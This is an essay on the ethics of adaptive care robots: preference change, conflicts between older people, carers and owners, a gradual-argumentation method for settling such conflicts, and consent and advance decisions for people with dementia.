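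The choice between these definitions depends on which changes are good for a person, so more data about her choices will not settle it. It matters whether she knew about the influence, agreed to it and would approve of it looking back. Lee and colleagues suggest that personalised remarks could help a robot persuade people to choose healthier snacks. Someone who has asked for help with her diet may welcome such remarks, but someone who has only asked for a snack may not.

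### The evidence from robots

None of the robot experiments in this section shows that a robot's adaptation changed what people wanted. To show that, researchers would have to measure people's preferences, assign some people to an adapting robot and others to one that behaves the same way for everyone, and then measure their preferences again. Each study has only part of this design.

The exhibition study measured preferences before and after visitors met the robots, but it compared two kinds of robot rather than an adaptive robot with a fixed one. Visitors may have discovered what they already liked rather than changed their preferences. The same question arises with people who tuned their own exoskeletons, because newcomers wanted a stronger push as they gained experience. People's preferences can change as they get used to a machine, even if the machine learns nothing about them.

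Lee and colleagues assigned people to a personalised or an ordinary robot, by corridor, and found that the two groups behaved differently. They measured cooperation by whether people granted favours, one of which was accepting a mystery snack instead of the one they had ordered. This suggests that a robot that remembers people can gain some influence over what they do. But accepting a different snack once does not show that someone's tastes have changed, and the researchers did not report whether people's later orders shifted.

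In the exercise study, people who compared pairs of exercises the robot chose tended to judge by how much they had enjoyed each one, and only three of 15 said they relied on preferences they already had. The researchers speculate that such a robot might lead people to reconsider what they like. They could not test this because they had no ranking from before the session.

A snack or exercise robot would allow a better test than the delivery game in which researchers trained people's answers, because people already have tastes in snacks and exercise. Participants could rank the options before they meet the robot, after two months with it, and again some weeks after it has gone. If the rankings in the group with the adapting robot moved further from the first one than other participants' rankings did, and stayed there after the robot had gone, the robot probably changed what people wanted.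 If the rankings moved back toward the first one, the robot changed only what people chose while it was there.

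## Care robots when the older person and the carer disagree

A care robot in someone's home often has several users, and they may want different things from it. Suppose an 80-year-old woman lives alone with a robot that her son bought. A nurse visits twice a week and uses the robot to check how much the woman walks. One night the woman falls, gets up unhurt and asks the robot not to tell anyone. Her son and the nurse would both want to know. Even if the robot knew exactly what each of them wanted, it would still need a way to decide whose wishes to follow.

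Each of the three has some claim to decide. The woman is the one who fell, and she may fear that a report will lead to a move to a care home. Her son paid for the robot and may have to look after her if she falls again and breaks a hip. The nurse may have a legal duty to act on signs of danger, and she knows more than the others about the dangers of a fall at 80.

However, these claims justify different powers. Paying for the robot may entitle the son to take it back, but it is a poor reason for telling him everything his mother does near it. The nurse can best judge how likely another fall is, but she can't judge from her training how much privacy is worth giving up to prevent one. If the nurse is legally required to act on any fall she hears about, the woman needs to know in advance what the robot will report. The woman's claim is strongest over her body and her information, and weaker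 over how her son and the nurse spend their time.

### What older people and carers thought

A European project asked 21 focus groups in the UK, France and the Netherlands about conflicts like this. The 123 participants were 55 older people, 38 professional carers and 30 informal carers (relatives, friends or volunteers). *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) compares the three kinds of group, while *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues) reports on the older people alone. Every group discussed the same four invented people, who each had a robot at home.

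Louis is 75 and uses his care robot to play poker online. He falls regularly, usually gets up by himself, and doesn't let the robot alert his family. After one fall he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to give him extra care. His family want to reprogram the robot to block the poker and report the falls.

Some older people and informal carers thought the gambling was Louis's own business. The professionals usually agreed, as long as he had the mental capacity to decide. Some professionals suspected that his children wanted to protect their inheritance. It was older participants who thought the family might have a legitimate interest, because relatives would have to deal with the consequences if he ran up debts.

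The groups were less sympathetic to his wish to hide his falls. The older people thought he was entitled to try to get up on his own, but were uncomfortable with letting him program the robot never to call for help. They disagreed about how serious the danger had to be before the robot overrode him. Some people in all three kinds of group thought his carers' interests should count too. One professional said his children could tell him that they would stop looking after him if he refused.

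Another character, Marie, is more like the woman who hid her fall. Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved more, but she is not honest with her nurse about how little she moves. The older people were the most willing of the three groups to let the robot pass on health information, although it would be observing them. Some still objected, and one called it "Big Brother-ish". A professional carer suggested that Marie and the nurse look at the robot's record together, so that the robot would not contradict her in front of the nurse. Some professionals also worried that a robot in a client's home would monitor their own work.

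Participants disagreed about who may change a robot's settings. Frank, who is 89 and isolated, doesn't want to try the online fishing forum his daughter found for him. One older participant said the daughter should not be allowed to program the robot against his wishes. Another thought she could add the forum and leave him to discover it, and a third suggested opening it and pretending to have pressed the wrong button. When Louis's daughters-in-law took away his walking sticks to make him use a frame, most participants thought the women should have asked a professional first. Many also wanted his sons to make such decisions, even though the daughters-in-law did much of the caring.

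These discussions show which reasons people find persuasive, but not how common each view is. Participants came largely from the project's existing panels, some had taken part in its earlier research, and they were judging stories rather than living with a robot. The older people also tended to assume that the characters had agreed to have the robot. One said that Marie ought to give it some attention because she had chosen to have it. This participant assumed that nobody had told her to either accept the robot or move into care. That reasoning is much weaker for a woman whose son bought and installed the robot.

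Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers' interests should sometimes prevail. For example, they consider gambling for fun less important than a relative's interest in not inheriting debts. The principle seems right, but the example depends on what the relative would lose. A son who would have to pay his father's rent has a much better case than one who would only inherit less.

Carers can also disagree among themselves. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that uses a camera to watch for falls in the bathroom. Medical staff were concerned about the older person's dignity and wanted the robot to stop filming when she asked. Caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their job. In response, the developers designed software that analyses the positions of the person's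 joints, so the robot does not have to store the camera images. This removes much of the conflict without either side having to give way. It would not help the woman who hid her fall, because she wants to keep the fall itself private.

### Does it matter who owns the robot?

The son might argue that he bought the robot, so it should do what he asks. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) compares this argument with responses to an earlier poll about self-driving cars, in which some people thought a car should protect its passengers first because the owner had paid for it. The cases differ because a car's owner is often a passenger, whereas the son is not the person the robot looks after.

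In a poll, the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, described a 68-year-old alcoholic who orders her care robot to bring her a drink against her doctor's advice, and a severely obese man who asks his robot for junk food after a stroke. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the 325 responses. More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if somebody else did. Yet when the poll asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split.

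The respondents were visitors to a robotics website who chose to answer, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The difference between the two ownership conditions is more informative, because the same people answered both. But respondents may have treated ownership as a clue to the robot's purpose, since a robot that a hospital sends home with a patient is probably there to treat her. The difference may therefore not show that people think paying for a robot gives someone authority over the patient. The poll also grouped relatives, hospitals and insurers as "someone else", although people might trust them to very different degrees.

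Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, explored this further in three workshops at the University of Cambridge. The 22 participants were six visitors to a science festival, 12 people at a conference for women in computer science, and four academics with an interest in the history and philosophy of science. They discussed robots that coach people in mental wellbeing, after either trying one or watching a video. The researchers grouped the concerns into four questions:

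1. How can people tell whether the robot is safe?
2. Whom did its makers have in mind, and whom did they consult?
3. Who owns the machine and the data it collects?
4. Why use a robot at all?

On the third question, the academics said they would not use a coaching robot if their employer could see the data. They expected to feel watched, and worried that an employer might make them act as if they were well. They thought it might be different if a healthcare provider owned the robot. Axelsson and colleagues noticed that participants often said "who owns the robot" when they meant who controls the data. These can be different people, since the son can own the robot while his mother controls its records. A company that neither of them has met may store the data.

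None of the workshops was about home care for older people, and the group was too small to show what older people think about ownership. But the questions apply to the woman and her son. If the manufacturer consulted only worried relatives, it may have built a robot that reports every fall by default. The fourth question may be the most useful, because an alarm button around her neck would let her call for help without recording anything else she does. Axelsson and colleagues also argue that people should be able to refuse a wellbeing robot without losing access to other support. In this case, the nurse would keep visiting even if the woman returned the robot.

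### Settling a disagreement by weighing arguments

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for a robot to settle disagreements itself. The method uses gradual argumentation, a branch of AI in which software scores each argument's strength from 0 to 1 and calculates how arguments strengthen or weaken each other.

Their example is a frailty assessment, a set of tests of how well an older person is coping physically and mentally. A robot leads the person through the tests, including a balance test. If a test goes wrong, the carer may want to repeat it to get a valid result, but the older person may be tired or in a hurry. The robot has to choose whether to repeat the test or move on.

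Before the session, the carer and the older person each pick the reasons they agree with from a list that the researchers drew up with health professionals and care recipients. Every reason has a starting strength, called its base score, and supports or attacks an option or another reason. The robot's observations also count as arguments. For example, if the person loses her balance, that supports the argument that she may fall, which supports moving on and attacks repeating the test.

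To find the strength of an option, the software first adds up the arguments on each side:

balance = (total strength of its supporters) − (total strength of its attackers)

It then moves the option up or down from its base score. The size of the move depends on the following fraction, which is always below 1:

shift = balance² / (1 + balance²)

If the balance is positive, the final strength is base score + (1 − base score) × shift. If it is negative, the final strength is base score − base score × shift. The software uses the same formulas for reasons that have supporters or attackers of their own, working from the outermost reasons towards the options.

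Suppose the carer wants to repeat any failed test because the robot sometimes measures badly and she believes in second chances. The older person is short of time and doesn't want to repeat any. All the base scores are 0.5. The carer has two reasons and the older person has one, so the balance for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The shift is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, which raises the strength of repeating to 0.6 and lowers that of moving on to 0.4.

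During the balance test, the older person loses her balance. This observation has a strength of 0.5 and supports the fall-risk argument, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. The balance for repeating falls to 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1, and the robot changes its decision:

| | For repeating | Against repeating | Strength of repeating | Strength of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the balance test | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
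| After she loses her balance | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.6 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

Unlike a robot that learns from comparisons, a robot using this method can take a new fact into account at once, without collecting more data or retraining. It also represents people's reasons, so it can respond when a reason no longer applies. In another example, a carer with a full schedule wants to move on rather than repeat tests, while the older person wants an accurate result. The carer's reason has a base score of 0.9 and the older person's has 0.7, so moving on scores higher, at 0.52 to 0.48. When several patients cancel, the carer lowers her reason's base score to 0.6, and repeating the tests then scores higher, at 0.505 to 0.495.

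### Who sets the numbers?

The robot either repeats the test or it doesn't, so these close results are not compromises. In both examples, every argument that supports one option attacks the other, so the more complicated part of the formula affects only the margin, and the option with the larger total wins, as in a weighted vote. The important decisions are therefore who gets to add arguments, how much each one weighs and how they connect.

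How reasons are connected can affect the outcome more than how many there are. Suppose the older person in the first example also says that she has another appointment and that a relative is waiting. In the published framework, these two reasons only support her claim to be short of time, raising its strength from 0.5 to 0.75. She now has three reasons to the carer's two, but still loses by 0.75 to 1.0. If all three counted directly against repeating, she would win by 1.5 to 1.0. Grouping them is reasonable because all three are about time, but someone made that choice before she arrived.

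Civit and colleagues also calculated what the robot would do for every possible combination of arguments, with all base scores at 0.5:

| Who wants to repeat the test | Repeat | Move on | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older person (carer objects) | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Carer (older person objects) | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |

These are shares of possible combinations, not predictions of how often each result would occur in a clinic. The robot usually moves on because most combinations include a risk of falling. When there is such a risk, the framework treats the two people differently. If the older person wants to repeat a test and the carer objects, the robot doesn't repeat it in any combination, but if their positions are reversed, it does so in 11.7% of combinations. One cause is that the prepared list offers carers three direct reasons for repeating a test and older people only one.

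The algorithm also checks for disagreement before it uses the result of the argument. If both people want to repeat the test, the robot repeats it even when the fall-risk argument is strong, unless a separate safety rule prevents this. If the older person wants to repeat it but the carer objects, the best the older person can get is a tie. This gives the carer something close to a veto, although the formulas don't explicitly include one.

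When there is no risk of falling and each person gives one reason of equal strength, the result is also a tie. The robot then needs a tie-breaking rule, such as asking them for more reasons or picking the most efficient option, so whoever wrote that rule decides the simplest disagreement between two people.

Another problem is that when people set their own base scores, those who exaggerate would do better than those who answer honestly. The older person who wanted an accurate result lost because her reason had a score of 0.7 and the carer's had 0.9. She could have won by raising her score to 1, and the carer could have forced a tie by doing the same. Civit and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect attempts to manipulate the result. They also consider giving carers' health arguments more weight because of carers' expertise, but warn that this could systematically favour carers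 and reduce the older person's autonomy.

A later paper, *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026), offers a partial solution by calculating base scores from a person's ranking of the arguments. In its example, a robot has to decide how fast to feed a patient whose niece is visiting. Eating slowly is safer but leaves less time with the niece. When every argument has a score of 0.5, the robot feeds the patient quickly. If the patient ranks safety above relaxation and relaxation above enjoyment, the scores might become 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the robot feeds her slowly.

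Rankings could also make exaggeration harder when two people disagree. If the software converts both rankings to the same scale, each person's most important reason gets the same score, however strongly they insist on it. But the scores then don't show when one person cares desperately and the other hardly at all. Using the same scale also gives their wishes equal weight, which may be wrong when only one of them is at risk of falling.

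A single total also mixes different kinds of claim. The carer's full schedule concerns her own time, while the risk of falling concerns the older person's safety. As with prosthetic ankles, someone has to decide how much each matters.

### Can people contest the result?

Supporters of the method can reply that every robot needs some rule for settling disagreements, and that people can at least inspect this one. An older person who is overruled could see that the fall-risk argument outweighed her wish to try again. She might answer that someone is standing by to catch her, a listed reason that weakens the fall-risk argument. She could not challenge the decision this way if it came from a neural network that had learned a policy from thousands of past cases. The inequalities described above are also known because the researchers published the formulas, the arguments and the results.

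This is a good reason to prefer argumentation to an opaque system, but the features that would let the older person understand and challenge decisions are mostly still planned. The robot in the 2025 work does not explain its decisions. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) still lists explanations, ways to challenge decisions and user studies as future work. Nobody has tested whether a tired 80-year-old in the middle of a frailty assessment would understand such an explanation, or feel able to dispute it in front of her carer.

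Understanding a decision also doesn't give her the power to change it. She may see that the fall-risk argument has a base score of 0.5 and think it should be 0.3, but she needs permission to edit it. Explanations can also reveal private information. In *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, Civit, Stower and colleagues list several levels of explanation, the fullest of which tells each person the other's reasons. If the robot told the nurse that the woman wants to keep a fall quiet because she is afraid of a care home, the explanation would disclose the fall.

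### Simpler rules

The same paper lists simpler ways to handle a conflict, such as choosing at random, following the expert, taking turns or waiting until people agree. In one of its examples, a user asks for a soda after a nutritionist has told the robot to cut down on sugar. If the robot refuses, he may fetch the soda himself and stop trusting the robot. It could instead offer him water and explain why, then tell the nutritionist that he accepted it but wasn't happy. The nutritionist might then agree to a few sodas a week. A compromise that people reach by talking to each other has more authority than one the robot calculates, because they have accepted it.

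Some conflicts leave no room for compromise, since the nurse either learns about the fall or doesn't. Here is what different rules would mean for the woman at home and for the older person in the frailty assessment, assuming that the clinic owns the assessment robot:

| Rule | Reporting the night-time fall | Repeating the balance test |
|---|---|---|
| The older person decides | It stays private | Only if she wants to |
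| The owner decides | The son chooses who hears about it | The clinic chooses |
| The expert decides | The nurse chooses | The professional chooses |
| Arguments with equal base scores | Depends on the list of reasons | Usually not |

Letting the robot's owner decide is a simple rule to program, but it is hard to defend. It would give the son control over his mother's information because he could afford a robot. If she were paying for the robot herself, she would lose that control when an insurer took over the payments. Ownership can justify limits on how people use the robot, but it does not justify access to their information, just as giving his mother a telephone would not entitle the son to listen to her calls.

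Letting the expert decide makes more sense when the question is medical, such as whether a test result is valid. But experts also decide things outside their expertise, and the professionals in the bathroom study disagreed about dignity and duty rather than medical facts.

"The care recipient decides" is arguably the best default rule for decisions about her own body and information. It is predictable, and she can understand it without seeing any numbers. Draper and colleagues argue that an older adult's refusal deserves the same respect as a younger adult's. But while the rule lets her decide whether to repeat a test, it doesn't oblige a busy carer to stay and supervise it. It also doesn't settle how much danger a robot should ignore when its owner's mother is lying on the floor and has told it not to call anyone.

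One way to handle that danger is to agree on the exceptions in advance. Jenkins and Draper suggest that an older person could decide beforehand what happens to information about her and review the decision from time to time. The woman could agree, for example, that the robot will keep a fall private if she gets up within five minutes and call for help if she doesn't. The nurse needs to know about this agreement, or she will take the robot's silence to mean there have been no falls. An argumentation system could still help with choices the agreement leaves open, such as when to remind the woman to walk.

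Draper and colleagues go further and argue that a provider may take a robot away if an older person agreed to it for a particular purpose and then refuses to cooperate. They think this is not coercion if the goals are reasonable and she understood the terms. This is fair when she has other ways to get help. If she can only get a drink or reach her medicine with the robot, the threat of losing it could make her accept almost any condition. Regular reviews give her a chance to renegotiate if she can still remember and understand what she agreed to.

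## Assistive robots for people with dementia

An agreement between an older person and her carers can stop working once she no longer remembers making it. Dementia, a lasting decline in memory, reasoning and other mental abilities, makes this likely. Suppose a retired teacher learned three years ago that she had Alzheimer's disease, a common cause of dementia. She had always walked every day, so she asked her family to keep her active. They bought a robot that reminds her at five every afternoon to do ten minutes of exercises. She did them for a long time, but now she says no and gets upset if the robot asks again.

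The person the robot serves sincerely made both the request and the refusal, so checking whose answers the robot recorded won't resolve the conflict between them.

*Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of personalising robots for people with dementia, points out that most methods for learning preferences assume that a person's preferences and abilities stay constant. Suppose the teacher accepted 90 of the first 100 reminders and refused the next 20. Software that treats her preference as fixed will estimate a 75% chance that she accepts the next reminder, because she has accepted 90 out of 120. Software that counts only the last 20 will estimate a chance near zero. The second estimate is probably better, but predicting her answer doesn't settle what the robot should do.

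Her answer may also depend on when the robot asks. Many people with dementia become more confused, anxious and agitated late in the day, which clinicians call sundowning. A robot that asks her to exercise only at five in the afternoon won't learn whether she would agree at ten in the morning.

### What these robots do

Kubota and colleagues give three examples of assistive robots for people with dementia. JESSIE is a tabletop robot that teaches people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment strategies for coping with memory problems. Spoonbot encourages people with late-stage dementia to eat by playing their favourite music and making movements for them to copy. PARO is a robotic seal that therapists use to provide comfort and company. Spoken reminders suit the early stages of dementia but stop working later, when music or a movement to copy may work better. A person who seems to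 refuse may only have failed to understand the reminder.

The article draws on the group's earlier work with carers and on other people's studies rather than on a new experiment, and the evidence is mixed. In one study, a robot adjusted the difficulty of a mental exercise to how well each person with dementia was doing, and their performance, engagement and enjoyment improved. This supports fitting a task to a person's ability, which is easier to measure than their preferences. Other studies found that PARO reduced stress and anxiety, but researchers have also associated its use with irritability and hallucinations in people with severe dementia.

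Kubota and colleagues group the dangers into four types: unsafe care when the robot is wrong about a person, loss of autonomy, isolation and exploitation. Accurate personalisation reduces the first danger but can increase the others. If the robot becomes good at getting the teacher to exercise, her family may leave her alone with it for longer. A company could also use the robot's data about her to sell her things.

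### After she refuses

A carer told the same research group about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who felt ill and wanted only popsicles, sometimes more than ten a day. The popsicles made her happy but upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar. Carers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her, so that they didn't have to.

Kubota and colleagues discuss three ways to divide control between a robot and a person with dementia. The first gives the person the final say, which protects her independence, but the robot can't intervene if she climbs on an unsteady chair. The second lets the robot overrule her when it detects danger, though they cite Sharkey and Sharkey's warning that restraining people for their own good could lead to "authoritarian robotics". The third lets her decide but has the robot explain, warn or change the subject. For example, it might tell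 her why another popsicle is a bad idea, or distract her with something else she likes.

They leave the choice open but expect people to want robots to put health and safety first, as human carers usually do. Putting health and safety first is more convincing for popsicles and unsteady chairs than for exercise. Ten popsicles can harm a woman with diabetes the same day, while the teacher loses very little by missing one exercise session. The case for pressing her to exercise gets stronger if she stops moving for weeks, but by then a nurse has had time to find out why.

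### Consent and responsibility

Informed consent means that a person understands what she is agreeing to and agrees voluntarily. Kubota and colleagues list three ways to get it from someone with dementia. She can consent directly while she is able to, leave instructions in advance, or have someone else decide on her behalf. They cite a recommendation to combine all three, but it doesn't specify which should prevail when they conflict. The teacher asked for the exercises earlier but now refuses them, and her daughter could decide either way.

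They also recommend "ongoing consent", in which the robot asks again at intervals and the person can withdraw at any time, by saying so or by showing distress. Under this rule, her refusal ends the session whatever she said three years ago. However, the robot has to recognise distress when she can no longer put it into words. Kubota and colleagues report that one widely used kind of face-analysis software was significantly less accurate for older people with dementia than for those without. A robot that relied on such software might miss distress in the people least able to withdraw consent in words.

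She may also have consented to less than her family assumes. Her request that they keep her active did not include permission for a robot to record her mood, movements and refusals for years. Her family needs separate consent for that.

If a robot persuades a woman with dementia to exercise and she falls, it may not be clear who is to blame, because a robot that learns can behave in ways that no programmer specified. Kubota and colleagues call this a "responsibility gap". The problem is worse when the robot learns from several people. In their example, a person with dementia enjoys baking, a carer doesn't want her to use the oven, and a clinician advises against desserts. Blame may also fall on whoever was nearest, such as a daughter who had little control over what the robot did.

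They favour placing responsibility on the researchers and developers, whose organisations should identify ethical problems in advance and assign people to resolve them. This makes sense for the robot's general design, including how many times it asks again after a refusal. But a developer cannot know that this woman's knee has started to hurt, so somebody who knows her has to be responsible for checking for such changes.

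### The authority of the earlier decision

Doctors and courts face a similar problem when a patient can no longer decide about her own treatment. Agnieszka Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, sets out the usual order of priority. Carers first follow any instructions the patient left. If there are none, they try to work out what she would have chosen, and if they know too little about her, they do what is generally good for a patient in her position. This order works well for permanently unconscious people, who have no present wishes that could conflict with their past ones, but a person with dementia may still have many wishes, and these may conflict with her earlier ones.

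In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) defends the authority of the earlier decision. He thinks the point of autonomy is to let each person shape her life according to her own values. The usual reason given for respecting a choice that seems bad for the person making it is that people know their own interests best. Dworkin rejects this reason because we also let people do things they admit are bad for them, such as smoking.

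On this view, a person has a right to autonomy only if she can still see particular choices as part of a whole life. Someone with mild dementia keeps the right if her choices are fairly stable and in character, but someone with serious dementia loses it if she wants quite different things from one lucid spell to the next. Her present wishes then cannot override what she decided while competent.

Dworkin supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in advance. If he changes his mind while competent, doctors should give him blood. But if an accident leaves him deranged and he then asks for blood, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy.

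The encyclopedia entry also describes an argument from Dworkin's 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. Dworkin distinguishes our interests in having good experiences, which lapse when we can no longer enjoy them, from our critical interests, which are in things we value for their own sake. For example, a sailor may want his beautiful boat preserved, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Similarly, the teacher could still have an interest in having led an active life after she has forgotten it.

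Dworkin's view supports the exercise robot less than it first appears to. He requires an actual past decision made with the present circumstances in mind, not a guess from someone's habits about what she would have wanted. A woman who said "keep me active" might have meant "even if I fight you", or she might never have imagined refusing. If she didn't foresee refusing, her earlier autonomy doesn't settle the matter, and her carers have to ask what is good for her. Dworkin's medical examples are also about withholding treatment, which doesn't require anyone to make the patient do anything, whereas getting a woman to exercise when she refuses to move takes coaxing or force.

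The view's greatest weakness is its harshness. Dworkin accepts that it has "austere consequences", because respecting a patient's autonomy could mean denying her life-prolonging care while she pleads for it. He allows that there may be other good reasons to give her what she asks for, but says that doing so would violate her autonomy. Under this view, the teacher would go through an upsetting scene every afternoon for the sake of a value she no longer recognises.

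### The interests she has now

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gives priority to the interests a person with dementia has now. According to the encyclopedia entry, she argues that decisions can affect only the present and future, so there is no use in serving past interests. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* discusses a woman known as Margo, who has Alzheimer's disease and seems very happy. Dworkin imagined that she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed dementia. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that carers should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

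She also doubts that people can make good decisions of this kind in advance. In *Advance Care Planning*, she writes that people face barriers to informed choice and are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like. The teacher may have asked to be kept active because she assumed that sitting still all afternoon would be miserable, but she may now find it pleasant.

A person's present interests can differ from her present wishes. If exercise eases the teacher's stiffness and helps her sleep, it may be in her interest now, even though she says no. Dresser's approach could therefore justify more encouragement than Dworkin's, particularly if the earlier request was vague. Carers would need to compare days with and without exercise, and weigh any benefits against the upset of being asked.

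This approach ignores much of a person. Dresser thinks it makes no sense to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely reduced mental abilities. If so, a robot that filmed such a patient undressed would not wrong her as long as she never noticed and the recording did no other harm. Many people would say the robot did wrong her, because she had always valued her privacy. Dworkin can explain their view because he thinks she still has her critical interests.

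Dresser has also argued that someone with severe dementia may no longer be the person who wrote the instructions, which would make them a stranger's instructions. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and admits that many of his conclusions depend on this. A weaker link between the two selves doesn't necessarily favour the present one, though. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that people have less reason to care about a future self who shares little of their psychology, yet he still sides with the earlier self when the later one is no longer a person in the full sense.

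### The values that remain

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Her encyclopedia entry explains that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the abilities to hold values and to act on them. Alzheimer's disease can damage the ability to act on values long before it damages the ability to hold them. Someone in the middle stages may still care about her family or believe in helping others, but be too confused to work out how to act on these values. Jaworska thinks that such a person's remaining values should guide her care, and that other people should help her act on them.

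Her carers therefore need to find out why she refuses. The teacher may be afraid of missing her daughter's call at five, in which case her refusal expresses something she values and the solution is to move the reminder. Or she may still like being useful, and might carry watering cans around the garden even though she won't lift her legs on command. She would then be staying active, as she once asked, for a reason that matters to her now.

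The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's account of autonomy suggests that even this threshold is too high. She thinks controlling one's own experience by making choices deserves protection in itself. A woman who doesn't want to stand up is exercising her will, whether or not her refusal reflects a value. Defenders of a higher threshold reply that expressing values has a different order of moral importance. But that reply is less persuasive when someone refuses exercise than when they refuse life-saving treatment, because their earlier self has much less at stake.

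It is hard to tell a value from a passing mood in someone who can't explain herself, and carers may more readily notice the values that suit them. A wish that recurs on different days and with different people is better evidence of a value than one remark, though it could also be a habit.

The three views would require different records:

| What has authority | What the robot records | What happens when she refuses |
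|---|---|---|
| Her earlier decision | The exact words of her request, their date and whether she foresaw refusing | If she has lost overall capacity and the request covers this case, the robot keeps encouraging her |
| Her present interests | Her comfort, sleep and mood on days with and without exercise | It continues only if the benefit to her now outweighs the upset |
| Her remaining values | What she still cares about, and what she was doing when she refused | It looks for an activity that serves those values, and otherwise stops |

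A robot that records only "accepted" or "refused" couldn't follow any of them properly. Software also shouldn't decide whether she has lost her capacity. Kubota and colleagues suggest that a robot's long-term observations could help clinicians decide that, which is a better use of the data.

### Are preferences the right target?

All three views can conflict with what she says she wants today, which raises the question of whether a robot should aim to satisfy preferences at all.

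The simplest position is that it should satisfy the preferences a person actually has. The teacher doesn't want to exercise, so the robot stops. This needs no expert to decide what is good for her, and it protects her from other people's plans. But she may be refusing because of a mistake. Suppose exercising once a day is worth 4 points to her, exercising a second time is worth −1, and resting is worth 0. If she is 90% sure that she has already done her exercises, the expected value of doing them is:

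0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5

She refuses, although she would happily agree if she remembered the morning correctly.

Informed-preference views allow for this. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The philosopher Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. The difference matters in dementia because a version of the teacher with perfect memory and reasoning wouldn't have the condition, so what she would enjoy is a poor guide. As an adviser in Railton's sense, she could take account of how frightening the reminders have become, and perhaps recommend leaving the actual teacher in peace.

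Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider informed preferences only a partial solution. They work when someone's preferences change because she learns something, but not when her values change, since the new values may be neither better nor worse informed than the old. If the teacher mistakenly thinks she has already exercised, the robot can tell her that she hasn't. If she believes it and still says no, she may have stopped caring about being active. In that case, more facts won't settle whether the robot should follow her old value or her new one.

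Preferences can also adapt to deprivation. Jon Elster, a social theorist, illustrated this with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people who have long lacked something important may stop wanting it, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are well off. The teacher may have stopped wanting to go out because nobody has had time to walk with her for a year, and the robot offers only leg lifts in front of a screen. Her refusal would then accurately reflect her preferences, but only among very poor options. The obvious test is to offer her a walk with her daughter.

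If she refuses that too, her preference may still be distorted, because one offer may not change a long-settled preference. But adaptation isn't always a distortion. Someone whose legs have become weak may learn to enjoy music in an armchair, and it would be cruel to treat that enjoyment as a symptom. Telling healthy adaptation from distortion requires some idea of what people need for a good life. Nussbaum proposed a list of basic capabilities, such as bodily health and the ability to play, but the list is too general to determine how hard to press a tired woman who refuses an activity.

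### Standards for the robot's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles and agreed on by the people they affect. Preferences would serve as evidence about how to meet those standards. They suggest that a good assistant makes clear when it is uncertain what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, and takes into account that her values may matter more than an immediate request. It also lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it respects other people.

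A standard for reminder robots might allow one reminder and one alternative, forbid any pretence or physical pressure, and require a message to the nurse after a week of refusals. A physiotherapist could reasonably encourage the teacher more firmly, because she can examine the sore knee and notice when to stop. Under such a standard, engineers could show experienced carers two responses to a refusal and ask which is better care, instead of which they like. The robot would still have to learn what time, music and activity suit this particular woman.

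Role-based standards have two weaknesses when a robot assists a person with dementia. "Respect her values" could mean the values she had three years ago or those she has now, so the standard leaves the dispute between Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska unresolved. She may also be unable to help agree the standard, while carers with their own claims on the robot can. People with early dementia could help write the rules, but they would be predicting a later life they haven't lived, which is Dresser's objection to advance instructions.

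### The charge of paternalism

A critic could call all these alternatives to actual preferences paternalism. Dworkin describes paternalism as forcing people to act in what the government deems their best interest, and a family or a robotics company can do much the same. If the robot overrides the teacher's recorded "no" for her own good, somebody has to judge what is good for her, and that person may be wrong or have something to gain. A tired carer benefits when the teacher is quiet, and a company benefits when she uses its product.

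One reply is that following her preferences also requires judgement. Somebody chose five o'clock and decided what "keep me active" covered and whether an afternoon refusal outweighs morning agreement. Doing nothing is also a choice, and she may be unable to protect herself from its consequences. Dworkin thinks that when someone has lost the capacity for autonomy, the right that remains is to have others decide in her best interests.

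The reply shows that carers can't avoid judgement, but some judgements are still more acceptable than others. A claim about what she wants has to be tested against what she says and does, whereas someone who claims to know what is good for her can dismiss every refusal as a symptom of the disease. People may also question her capacity only when she disagrees with them, since probably nobody would have asked whether she understood if she had said yes at five o'clock.

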